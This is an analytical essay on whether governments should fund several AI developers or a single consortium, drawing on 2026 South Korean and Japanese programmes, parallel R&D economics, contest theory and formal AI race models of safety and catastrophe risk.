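# State funding for AI: backing many developers or one, and the effects on racing, safety and oversight

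## The choice between funding many developers and funding one

Governments that want advanced AI developed at home can fund it in two broad ways. Under portfolio funding, the state supports several competing developers. Under single-consortium funding, it concentrates its support on one company or joint venture. When governments faced the same choice with aircraft and computer chips, the debate was mostly about cost and the chance of getting something useful. With AI, the choice also affects how hard developers race one another, how much they spend on making their systems safe, and how much say a government keeps over technology it has paid for.

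In 2026 South Korea was backing several AI developers, while Japan was backing one. South Korea had started with five teams, all building a national foundation model (a large general-purpose model that other firms adapt to their own uses), and it dropped teams after each evaluation. Three remained by August, as Lee reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). Japan chose Noetra, a company whose core members are SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda. News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others* puts the expected support at about 1 trillion yen (roughly US$6 billion) over five years.

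By October the Korean government was having second thoughts and planning another, much larger programme. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung, whom Nam quotes in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026), described the decision as one between "simply giving more GPUs to companies and having them compete" and pooling everything in one effort. (GPUs, graphics processing units, are the specialised chips that train and run AI models.)

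### Why states pay at all

The usual economic case for subsidy rests on spillovers. A firm that trains a large model also trains engineers, tries out methods that others copy, and gives other firms something to build on. It cannot charge for most of this, so private investors put in less than the work is worth to the country. Japan included a spillover in its funding terms. *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*, the funding agency NEDO's basic plan for the programme that Noetra now carries out, provides for Japanese developers to receive the model's trained weights, the learned numbers that let someone else run and adapt it.

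NEDO also argues that the up-front cost of GPUs is probably too high for any one Japanese company. On its own, this is a weaker argument, since investors pay for very expensive projects when they expect a return. It is stronger when combined with another remark in the plan, that the existence of a market for such a model may depend heavily on foreign governments' trade controls, which a private investor can do little about.

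The security case became much more concrete in June 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to get licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. News On Japan reports that the department had lifted its controls on Claude Fable 5 by the end of the month, but other governments had now seen that they could lose access. They were already worried about depending on foreign suppliers, as *Sovereign AI* (2025) records, and not only because access could be cut off suddenly. Part of NEDO's complaint is that if Japanese firms build on foreign models, the amount of electricity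 Japanese AI uses will depend partly on foreign companies' business strategies and their home countries' energy conditions.

Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that most states can spend enough to catch up with the leaders. The cost of training a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability reached so far) multiplies by 2 to 3.5 every year, and two countries hold about nine tenths of the relevant computing power. Woodward and Rogoyski think smaller states can realistically control where and how models run, and the data and rules around them, but cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace.

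These motives favour different programme designs. A government that wants spillovers has good reason to fund many developers and require them to publish. If it fears a cut-off, one adequate domestic model may be enough, though a country with only one has a new single point of failure. A government that wants to match the frontier has reason to fund few developers, because a budget large enough for one competitive training run may produce only uncompetitive models if it is split among five.

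### The forms that support can take

Between a broad grant scheme and a single state laboratory lie several intermediate forms.

| Form | Who receives support | Competition among recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to many | Several developers, sometimes dozens, often with a modest sum or some cheap computing power each | Lasts as long as the programme |
| Funding tournament | A portfolio that shrinks by planned eliminations until one or a few recipients remain | Strong early on, weak or absent after the last cut |
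| Two permanent suppliers | Two developers able to do the same job | Continues indefinitely, because the state keeps both in business |
| One consortium | One company or joint venture | None for the public money |
| One state project | A government organisation, with companies as its contractors | None, except among contractors |

In procurement, the two-supplier form is called second sourcing, which means keeping at least two suppliers able to do the same job. A national champion is a company or consortium that a state favours as its representative in world competition. Governments can appoint one directly, but a tournament may also produce one, because the last remaining firm has both public money and official recognition as the best.

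Tournaments depend on stage gates, scheduled evaluations that decide whether a recipient gets the next instalment of support. A sole recipient can face them too. Under NEDO's plan, a committee of outside experts assesses the model every year and judges whether the project should continue, based on the model's performance and on developments in the technology. But the threat to end support is less credible with a sole recipient, because both sides know that the ministry would have nothing to show for its money, whereas in a tournament it would still have the other teams.

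A government can set other features of its funding independently of the number of recipients. One is duration. Japan's programme runs for five fiscal years, while a one-year grant keeps a developer focused on the next application. Another is what the recipients share, which may matter as much as their number. They can share chips, training data, research findings or finished models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which laboratories slow down to the pace they would choose together if they all publish their capability findings immediately, because none of them can then get ahead. Gan notes that real releases fall well short of this ideal because they come late and leave things out. Even so, many developers under strong sharing rules could in principle race less than two secretive ones.

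Ownership also depends on the type of funding. A plain grant usually lets the recipient own the result. Equity investment, which South Korea has chosen for its new programme, gives the state a share of any returns. A research commission like Japan's lets the funder attach terms to the result.

State support can end on a fixed date, when a developer fails a review, when the state sells its shares, or when ministers change their minds. In September 2026, after the Korean teams had survived two rounds, Nam reported in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026) that the government was reviewing whether to hold the final evaluation. The government then decided to hold it.

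Funding several organisations also does not guarantee several technical approaches. A government that funds five firms may get five versions of the same thing, particularly if it scores them all on the same benchmarks and gives the money to the highest scorer. A single organisation can run several lines of research in parallel and drop the failures. Japan's project does this to a small extent. NEDO's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*, a short outline of the project, assigns model-building to Noetra and gives a public research institute a separate track for theory and new architectures. But a single management might stop paying for an approach that threatens its main product, which is the best reason to think that having separate organisations still has some value. Anyone who argues for a portfolio on grounds of diversity should check that the approaches differ.

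### Three races

People who say that funding several developers "creates a race" may mean any of three races. In the first, the funded developers compete with one another for the next tranche of funding or the final prize. In the second, they compete for customers and staff with firms at home and abroad that get nothing from the programme. In the third, states compete with one another, or believe they do.

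Success in one of these does not guarantee success in another. The Korean startup Motif Technologies lost its place in the national contest in August 2026 even though, by Lee's account, its model ranked tenth worldwide on one widely used index, above every other model from outside the United States and China. The ministry had put more weight on usability and practical application.

Putting all the money into one consortium ends the race for public money but not the other two races. It may even intensify the race between states, because a government that has backed one company has a strong motive to present that choice as a matter of national survival. Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project* lists catching up with the United States and China as an aim of the Japanese programme, and *Noetra's CEO calls his robot AI startup a 'last chance' for Japan* (Stan, 2026)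 reports that Noetra's chief executive, Hironobu Tamba, has called the company a "last chance" for Japan. The claim that a consortium reduces racing therefore needs to be qualified by which rivals are meant, because merging the domestic ones may change very little if the rivals that matter are foreign.

### Three questions to ask of any programme

Programmes as different as an aircraft consortium and an AI contest can be compared by asking how each programme's funding affected racing pressure, safety investment and the government's oversight leverage.

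Racing pressure is the incentive to move faster and cut precautions because a rival may get there first. Gan splits it into two parts. Each developer wants the prize for arriving early, and each bears only some of the extra danger its speed creates, since a catastrophe would hit its rivals too. Merging the developers would remove both parts among them, but it would not make the merged firm count harm to people outside the industry. Good evidence of racing pressure would be a release date that moved forward after a rival's announcement, or a test that managers shortened to keep a schedule. The best evidence would be a change in a developer's behaviour when a competitor dropped out. Speed alone is poor evidence, since a developer may be fast because it has more compute (processing power) or better engineers.

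Safety investment is the money, time, staff and computing power used to make a system safe rather than more capable. The safety tax is the performance or time a developer gives up by taking precautions. Indicators include budgets, the size of safety teams, weeks of testing before release, and delays a developer accepted because of test results. For AI, the share of compute used for safety would be especially useful, but it is hard to find. Gan's baseline of 5 per cent is an assumption, not a measurement. In older industries, the nearest equivalents are activities such as certification and flight testing.

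Safety spending can rise during a funding programme without the programme causing it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a supplier whose business customers bear costs when its AI is unsafe, so they will pay more for access to a safer model. In this setting, subsidies raise the supplier's safety investment, but competition among the customers generally does too, and that competition is unrelated to how many developers a state funds.

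Oversight leverage is a government's practical power to impose conditions on a developer and enforce them. Written conditions are some evidence of leverage, but it is stronger evidence if inspectors got access they had asked for, or if a ministry withheld a payment and the recipient changed its plans to its own disadvantage. A condition that the developer would have met anyway shows almost nothing. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed an accord with the White House that commits them to safety controls and audits, but as Gan points out, it carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed. The accord is weak evidence of leverage until a company breaks its terms and faces consequences. Elimination from a tournament is a real sanction by comparison, though it applies only to the things that the judges score.

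### Rescue and capture

A soft budget constraint is a recipient's well-founded expectation that the state will rescue it if it fails. The term comes from the Hungarian economist János Kornai, who watched socialist governments cover the losses of state firms year after year. Even a government that means to be strict can create this expectation. Suppose a ministry has spent 100 on a project and the company says it needs another 40 to deliver something worth 60. Nobody would have approved 140 for a result worth 60, but the first 100 is already spent, and paying 40 to get 60 is better than cancelling, so the ministry pays. A company that foresees this has less reason to control its costs from the start or to fear losing its funding if it ignores a safety condition. The government can more easily refuse to pay if a second developer has a usable product, unless both developers are in trouble at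 once or each has its own political protectors.

Governments can encourage the expectation without promising anything. At a parliamentary hearing in October 2026, South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, warned that failure of the new AI programme could have serious effects across the economy, and said he would work with the assembly to make sure it succeeded (서, 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*). This was not a guarantee, but a future recipient could still form that expectation from his remarks.

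Regulatory capture is the process by which officials who are supposed to control an industry come to serve it. It seldom needs bribery, because officials rely on the company for technical information, hope to work there one day, or have reputations that depend on its success. State ownership adds a motive, because a government that holds shares loses money when it imposes a costly delay. At the same hearing, the opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha objected that a company with 16 trillion won of capital, about 5 trillion of it public, could become an exclusive privilege for a particular group. Bae replied that the ministry, expecting accusations of favouritism, had already replaced a plan to give the work to the two winners of the national contest with an open call, and had switched from grants to equity. An open call addresses favouritism in choosing the recipient but does less to prevent capture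 afterwards, and the equity stake may make capture worse. Funding several developers would give officials other sources of information, and each developer would have reason to expose its rivals' inflated claims. But they would all want a larger programme and may well lobby for it together.

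## When several smaller bets beat one large bet

If a government splits a fixed budget among several developers, each gets less money. But the government needs only one good model, so when nobody can tell in advance which team will do best, funding several teams and keeping the best result can produce a better model than funding one team generously.

The idea comes from weapons research. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a study for the research institute RAND, Nelson (1959) recommended that the US Air Force run parallel projects when it wanted a large technical advance, did not know which design was best, and could build prototypes for a small part of the total cost. In 1961 he illustrated the argument with a fighter aircraft, and Scherer (2011) later re-examined the numbers in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. In his example, Nelson assumed that building and flying a prototype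 costs 10 million dollars and takes 20 months. There is a 40 per cent chance that the design is good and needs another 50 million dollars and 20 months. Otherwise it needs another 100 million dollars and 50 months.

With one prototype, the expected cost is 90 million dollars and the expected time is 58 months. With two, the chance that at least one is good rises to 64 per cent, and the expected cost and time fall to 88 million dollars and 50.8 months, even though the Air Force pays for an aircraft it will discard. A third prototype raises the expected cost to about 91 million dollars but cuts the time to about 46 months, which is worth it if a month's delay costs a million dollars, as Nelson assumed.

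Scherer objects that Nelson left out a cheaper option, which is to build one prototype, test it, and start again if the design is poor. Trying up to three designs in sequence has an expected cost of 80.4 million dollars but takes 65.7 months. The benefit of parallel work is mostly that it saves time. On these numbers, a buyer who values saving a month at less than about half a million dollars does better trying designs in sequence than building two prototypes at once. A government that believes it is racing another state will value each month saved much more highly, so the race between states is a reason to fund several developers at home.

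The atomic bomb programme shows how hard it can be to pick the best method early. In May 1942 the US authorities were backing five ways of producing the nuclear material, and expected each to cost about 100 million dollars. According to Scherer, the ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were one of the two favourites in December 1941, so a programme that chose a single method then could easily have chosen them. But engineers could not get them to work well enough, and the authorities cancelled the production plant less than a year later.

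### How much better is the best of several?

Suppose a funder judges models on some scale, and that teams with equal budgets would get scores that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Here σ measures the funder's uncertainty about how well any one team will do. If the results are independent, the expected score of the best of n teams is μ + σ × e(n), where

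e(n) = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(n−1) dx.

In this formula, φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw falls below x. The integrand is x multiplied by the likelihood that one of the n teams scores x and all the others score less. For one to five teams, e(n) is 0, 0.56, 0.85, 1.03 and 1.16. The second team adds 0.56 standard deviations, and the fifth adds only 0.13.

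Against this gain stands the cost of giving each team less compute. Performance in AI tends to rise by roughly equal steps each time compute doubles, so suppose that each halving costs b points. Splitting the budget among n teams halves each team's compute log₂(n) times. The split pays when

σ × e(n) > b × log₂(n).

| Teams | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Halvings of each team's compute | Ratio σ/b above which the split beats one team |
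|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.58 | 1.87 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2 | 1.94 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.32 | 2.00 |

If b is 3 points and σ is 8, a government that funds two teams instead of one gains 4.5 points from having a choice and loses 3 from the smaller budgets, a net gain of 1.5. With five teams it gains 9.3 and loses 7.0, a net gain of 2.3. If σ is 4 instead, the government ends up 0.7 points worse off with two teams than with one, and 2.3 points worse off with five.

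The best number of teams is very sensitive to the ratio σ/b. One team is best below 1.77, two are best between 1.77 and 2.07, and at least five are best above 2.41. No ministry can estimate the ratio that precisely, so the formula is more useful for showing which factors matter than for choosing between three teams and four. It also covers only performance, so it leaves out other effects of adding developers, including those on safety.

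The compute that developers already have affects how much is lost by splitting government support. Suppose the government offers one unit of compute and each of two companies already has half a unit. If the government picks one company, that company has 1.5 units to work with. If it splits the offer equally, each has 1 unit, a loss of 0.58 halvings instead of a whole one, and the ratio at which funding two teams becomes worthwhile falls from 1.77 to about 1.04. But a joint venture in which both companies pool their compute would have 2 units, so splitting would again lose a whole halving. The case for funding two developers is therefore stronger when the alternative is one company than when it is a consortium that pools its members' compute.

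Assuming that results are normally distributed may also understate the value of variety. Scherer reports that the most profitable tenth of innovations earned 48 to 93 per cent of all profits in the samples he and a colleague studied. When profits are this concentrated, an extra attempt has a small chance of being worth more than all the others combined. This matters more if the government cares about economic value than if it cares about a benchmark score, because benchmark scores usually have a ceiling.

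### What stage gates recover

In a funding tournament, a government pays for five cheap trials and then gives the rest of the money to the most promising team. The practical argument for this is that the government does not have to choose between one full budget and five small ones.

In the case above where splitting failed, with σ = 4 and b = 3, the government could instead give each of five teams 5 per cent of the budget for a trial and then give the winner the remaining 75 per cent. Even if the trial compute contributed nothing to the final model, the winner would lose only 0.42 halvings, or about 1.2 points. If the trial identified the best team without error, the government would gain 4.7 points and end up 3.4 points better off than with a single team, whereas the permanent five-way split left it 2.3 points worse off.

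Trials are never that accurate. If the correlation between a team's trial score and its full-scale result is ρ, the gain from choosing shrinks to ρ × σ × e(n). With ρ = 0.5, the government is still about 1.1 points ahead, and it breaks even when ρ is about 0.27. The main weakness of trials is that small models may not predict how large ones perform. A method that works only at scale will be eliminated, and teams that know the test can prepare for it in ways that don't improve the final model.

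A single gate, where the funder checks the results so far before paying for more attempts, probably brings most of the benefit. Scherer calculated the best plan for a search in which each attempt costs 1,000 dollars and has a 1 per cent chance of success. Spreading the attempts over two periods instead of one raised expected profit substantially, but a third and fourth period added little. With benefits of 25,000 dollars a year, the best one-period plan had 108 attempts and a 66 per cent chance of success. The best two-period plan allowed for 174 attempts and had an 83 per cent chance, but the expected time rose from 1 year to 1.42. Scherer assumed that nobody learns from the failures, and a gate is worth more if they do.

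Nelson's condition that prototypes be cheap applies only partly to AI. A small training run is cheap compared with a full one, but it resembles the finished model less closely than a flying prototype resembles the finished fighter. RAND's *Exploring Parallel Development in the Context of Agile Acquisition* warns that parallel development does not suit every programme, and that planners must assess the maturity of key subsystems accurately and manage integration explicitly. A ministry that cannot judge models well will benefit less from a gate.

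### When the bets are too similar

These calculations all assume that the teams' results are independent. If every pair of results has correlation r, the gain from choosing the best is multiplied by √(1 − r). At r = 0.5, two teams beat one only if σ/b exceeds 2.5, and five beat one only if σ/b exceeds 2.8. If the teams all succeed or fail together, choosing among them gains nothing, while splitting the compute still lowers each team's expected result by as much as before.

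Competition can push teams towards the same method. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, compared the projects that two rivals would choose in a winner-takes-all race with the pair best for society. They found that the rivals choose projects that are too similar, because each gains only from its own success, while society benefits as long as at least one project works, no matter whose it is.

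Teams competing for a prize may choose the same method even when different methods would make it more likely that one of them succeeds. In a simple example, one team uses the standard method, which has a 40 per cent chance of working. If a second team copies it, both succeed or fail together and split the prize, so the second team expects 20 per cent of the prize on average. An unusual method would work 20 per cent of the time, independently of the standard one. The second team would expect only 16 per cent of the prize from using it, because it would have to split the prize if both methods worked, so it copies the standard method instead. But the unusual method would have raised the chance that at least one team succeeds from 40 to 52 per cent. A government could correct this by reserving a place for a team with a different method, even if that team looks weaker on its own.

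Dasgupta and Maskin derive the result for two symmetric rivals and under particular assumptions about how the correlation between projects changes as they become more similar, so it is only a tendency. In the same setting, they find that rivals spend too much on raising their chances and often take too much risk, because a rival loses more than society does when the other wins. They also allow that one project is better than a diverse pair if returns to scale are large enough, an exception that matters a great deal for AI.

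A single organisation would not face this pressure to copy, but Scherer points out that it may favour certain broad approaches in all its parallel trials, which would make its results correlated too.

### Why a sponsor may want only two contestants

So far we have assumed that each team works equally hard however many rivals it has. Economists who study contests doubt this. In *Digging for Golden Carrots*, Taylor (1995) explains that research is hard to buy by ordinary contract because the sponsor cannot see how hard the researchers work and a court cannot verify how good the result is. A fixed prize for the best entry avoids both problems, but each researcher's effort falls as the number of contestants grows, so the sponsor should limit entry.

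Fullerton, Linster and colleagues (1999), in *Acquisition Reform*, explain the model as draws from a hat. In each period a firm can pay a fixed cost for one random draw, which represents a round of research. At the end it submits its best draw. A firm does best to keep drawing until it gets a value above a certain threshold. With more rivals, each draw has a smaller chance of winning the prize, so firms stop sooner. The sponsor can charge an entry fee to recover some of the firms' expected winnings.

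The simplest textbook contest shows roughly how large the effect is. In it, each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, and each of n identical contestants spends (n − 1)/n² of the prize's value. That is 25 per cent with two contestants and 16 per cent with five. Total spending rises from 50 to 80 per cent of the prize's value, but it is divided among more contestants, all but one of whom lose.

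The case for a small field is stronger when contestants differ in ability. Fullerton and McAfee (1999), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, found that the best number of contestants is two for a large class of contests. The sponsor then mainly needs to find the two best-qualified firms. They show that ordinary auctions for the places often fail to do this, and propose a different kind in which all bidders pay. Che and Gale (2003), in *Optimal Design of Research Contests*, also find that two is best. In their best design, two suppliers develop the product and then bid the prize they want for it. If one supplier is more efficient, the sponsor should handicap it, because a clear favourite can win without trying hard and its opponent may see no point in trying.

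These results depend on assumptions that fit AI programmes unevenly. Che and Gale leave luck out of the research itself, so extra attempts of the kind Nelson had in mind bring no benefit in their model. Taylor includes luck, but all his firms draw their results from the same distribution, so one firm that pays for ten attempts searches as widely as ten firms that pay for one each. That is no longer true if separate organisations know different things. Governments usually pay part of the contestants' costs during the work instead of only offering a prize at the end, and AI developers compete for customers whether or not they win the contest. Both conditions weaken the link between the number of rivals and effort.

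Fullerton and colleagues tested Taylor's model on 103 students at the University of New Mexico, who paid for random numbers between 0 and 999, hoping to draw the highest in their group. Average behaviour was close to the model's predictions, although some students searched too much and others too little. With many competitors and many periods, those who searched too much had time to outweigh the others, and the groups as a whole overspent. Fullerton and colleagues warn that the sponsor of a long contest with many entrants could bankrupt some of its own research firms.

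They also see tournaments as a way to reduce the need for oversight, since the prize gives firms a reason to work hard without inspectors checking their effort. But a ministry that awards an AI prize for benchmark scores still needs inspectors to check safety.

### Evidence from 9,661 programming contests

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) measured both the loss of effort and the gain from extra attempts in one set of data. It used records from 2001 to 2007 of regular contests run by the company TopCoder, in which programmers had 75 minutes to solve three problems and competed directly in groups of up to 20. The records covered 645 problems and 9,661 combinations of a group and a problem. Nearly all the groups had between 15 and 20 members, and the exact number depended largely on how many people had registered and how many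 failed to turn up. The researchers could therefore compare groups of different sizes working on the same problem, adjusting for skill.

Each additional competitor lowered the average score by about 4.6 points, from a typical group average of 283. Scores fell across the distribution, most of all near the top. But the winning score fell by only 0.9 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero, because the extra chance of an exceptional answer offset nearly all of the loss.

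The effect of adding competitors depended heavily on the type of problem. About half the problems belonged to a single field and had a standard solution method. On these, each additional competitor lowered the winning score by about 5.5 points. The other problems combined several fields, so it was less clear how to approach them and who would win. On these, each additional competitor raised the winning score by about 2.2 points, even though the average score still fell.

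This is good evidence that both effects exist and that which is larger depends on uncertainty. It is weaker evidence of how large they would be in an AI programme. Boudreau and colleagues inferred effort from scores, and because the time was fixed at 75 minutes, effort could only mean concentration. They note that their data contain no decisions about capital or working hours. Going from 15 programmers to 20 is also very different from going from one laboratory to five, and a new TopCoder entrant did not take compute away from the others. In AI, the gain from an extra competitor must also outweigh the effect of the compute the others lose.

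A ministry can still use the distinction between the two kinds of problem. Reproducing a known type of language model is closer to a single-field problem, for which a small number of contestants makes sense. Searching for a new architecture, or for a model that can control many kinds of robot, is more like the uncertain problems.

### Chinese subsidies and productivity

*Industrial Policy and Competition* (Aghion, Cai, Dewatripont and colleagues, 2015) studied how subsidies, tax holidays, loans and tariffs related to productivity growth among medium-sized and large Chinese enterprises between 1998 and 2007. It measured competition with the Lerner index, which is based on how far firms can raise prices above their costs. State support was associated with higher productivity growth when it went to sectors that were already competitive. The same was true when the state spread support across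 more of the firms in a sector, or directed it to younger and more productive ones.

The likely reason is that subsidizing several firms keeps them competing, whereas a sole recipient can relax. But officials did not hand out the money at random. They may have spread it widely in sectors that were about to grow anyway, or concentrated it to help a large, failing employer, and either choice would produce the same pattern. Statistical controls reduce this problem but don't remove it. Higher prices can also raise productivity figures that are based on sales.

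Even if the effect is causal, the study found it in sectors where many firms could operate at an efficient size. A textile or machinery maker that gets a fifth of a subsidy can still run a good factory. The study therefore gives governments a reason not to give all their support to one firm in an ordinary industry, but it cannot show whether two, three or five AI developers is the right number.

### The smallest budget that can compete

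The formula for splitting compute assumes that each halving lowers performance by the same number of points. This stops being realistic when a model gets so little compute that it is too weak for anyone to want, since two such models are worth no more than one. If a competitive attempt needs a minimum budget, the government can fund only as many competitive teams as its total budget allows, however uncertain it is about which will win.

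For a frontier model, that minimum is rising quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that training costs multiply by 2 to 3.5 every year. A government that can afford five frontier attempts a year today could, on the same budget, afford only one after about 2.3 years at the lower rate, or 1.3 years at the higher one. To keep the same number of teams at the frontier through a five-year programme, it would have to spend between 16 and 150 times as much in the fifth year as in the first. A developer also has to pay for experiments, failed runs and staff, so it needs more than the price of the final training run.

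The minimum is lower for a government that will accept a model somewhat behind the frontier. Motif, the Korean startup whose model ranked tenth worldwide on one index, shared state support with other teams. Developers who follow the leaders can spend less than the leaders did because they can copy published methods and avoid others' mistakes. A ministry that wants good domestic models for hospitals and factories may be able to fund several teams for years. A ministry that insists on matching the leaders will have to raise its budget every year or plan from the start to drop teams.

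## What race models say about the number of developers

Adding developers may also change how much care each of them takes. In most formal models of AI races, developers take more care when there are fewer of them. In several models, though, it matters at least as much which developer gets the money and on what terms.

### Capability minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work starts from. In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the other teams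 took.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth at most s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). Overtaking pays when

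s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader therefore takes as much care as it can without giving the second team a reason to overtake. Its safety level is Δ/e, the capability gap divided by enmity, capped at 1. With capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader's safety level rises to 0.4.

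When µ = 1, n random capabilities divide the range from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps that are equal on average, so the average lead is 1/(n + 1). With e = 1, average safety is also 1/(n + 1), which is 0.33 for two teams, 0.25 for three and 0.17 for five. This matches the published formula for the risk of disaster in this case, 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), which gives 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five.

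Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that do not even know that. In the last case a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and each win is worth an extra s × e. But it also adds a risk of ε in the one case out of n in which it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at s = µ/(en). The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

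| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every row but one. The exception is when capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability (µ = 10, e = 1). In that case, the risk falls from 1.3 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

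Enmity between teams affects the danger about as much as the number of teams does. When capabilities are public, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 are about as dangerous as two with an enmity of 1. Enmity here includes ordinary commercial motives, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the same model, notes that firms may mind losing less if the first-mover advantage is weak. A government can influence how much they mind through its funding terms. If the winner of a national programme has to share its AI model with the losers, as Japan's programme requires for Japanese developers, losing is less bad for them, and in the race model every team can then take more precautions.

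### Funding the leader, the runner-up or an outsider

When capabilities are public, only the gap between the top two teams affects safety. If a state funds a new team that comes in fourth, safety doesn't change. If the new team's capability is random, a sixth team has a one in three chance of landing in the top two, and average safety falls only from 0.17 to 0.14. Funding that brings the second team closer to the first has a much larger effect. If it narrows the lead from 0.3 to 0.1, the leader's safety at e = 1 also falls by 0.2. Funding the leader widens the gap and makes the race safer.

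Merging domestic developers into a national champion can therefore make a race more dangerous, even though it leaves fewer developers, because the merged company may be a closer rival to a foreign leader. Suppose a foreign laboratory leads with a capability of 0.9 and the best of five domestic developers is at 0.5. If the government merges the five into one company that reaches 0.8, the foreign laboratory's lead shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1, and it cuts its safety level from 0.4 to 0.1. A merger helps when the two leading developers are both domestic. If they are at 0.9 and 0.85 and the nearest foreign laboratory is at 0.6, merging them widens the lead from 0.05 to at least 0.3.

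Which case applies depends on the country. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI supply chains, counts 164 frontier models released in 2025, of which Chinese organisations produced 79 and American ones 68. A Korean or Japanese national champion would therefore start behind developers in both China and the United States. Merging American developers would remove some close rivals, which is part of the argument for a single Western project, but Chinese developers would remain. If they are close behind, the merged project would still be in a two-team race, where average safety is only a third on the assumptions above.

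### Splitting a fixed budget

Armstrong and colleagues treat capability as given, so a team's budget plays no part in their model. The model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) is closer to a funding decision because firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. In this model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

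They also find that giving each firm more resources reduces the risk only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Below it, succeeding has a positive expected value for each firm. Above it, each firm races even though it expects the outcome to be bad for it, and extra resources increase the risk. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a firm would still race because a catastrophe would hit it whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. She concludes that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. On this view, funding many developers generously is a bad idea, though no one knows the critical number for real AI developers.

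Gan's quantitative model of a similar race covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its compute to put into capability research. In the model, slower progress reduces the danger because safety knowledge has more time to build up.

| Laboratories | Compute used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
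|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule on research | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the figures in the row for three racing laboratories, 18 months and 75 per cent, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the model's parameters to reproduce them. The useful results are the changes when a laboratory enters or leaves. Going from three laboratories to two reduces the risk only about a third as much as a rule that binds everyone. When Gan starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead, the common rule cuts it to about 4 per cent.

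Gan also keeps each laboratory's compute the same when another one enters. A state that split a fixed budget would give each laboratory less and slow them all somewhat, so the table may exaggerate the danger of a portfolio. In the main version, Gan assumes that the number of laboratories affects risk only by making them go faster. If each additional laboratory also brings its own danger, laboratories may slow down as others join, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, from one laboratory to five.

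### When cheaper compute buys safety

Much state support for AI consists of chips or cheap access to them. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, asked whether this makes developers more careful. In their model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

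In this model, "safety" is the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster. A and B measure how productive the developer is at producing safety and performance, while α and β measure how quickly each increases with more compute. The key parameter is θ, the safety tax. When θ is high, a more capable system is much harder to make safe. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of all developers' combined performance.

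If compute gets cheaper and a developer doubles both uses, its safety is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). With α = β = 0.5 and θ = 0.5, the odds of avoiding disaster rise by 19 per cent. With θ = 1.5 they fall by 16 per cent, because the difficulty of controlling the system has grown faster than the safety work has improved. Developers can also change the proportions, but when Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically for identical developers, they still found that cheaper compute makes the outcome safer if θ is below α/β and more dangerous if it is above.

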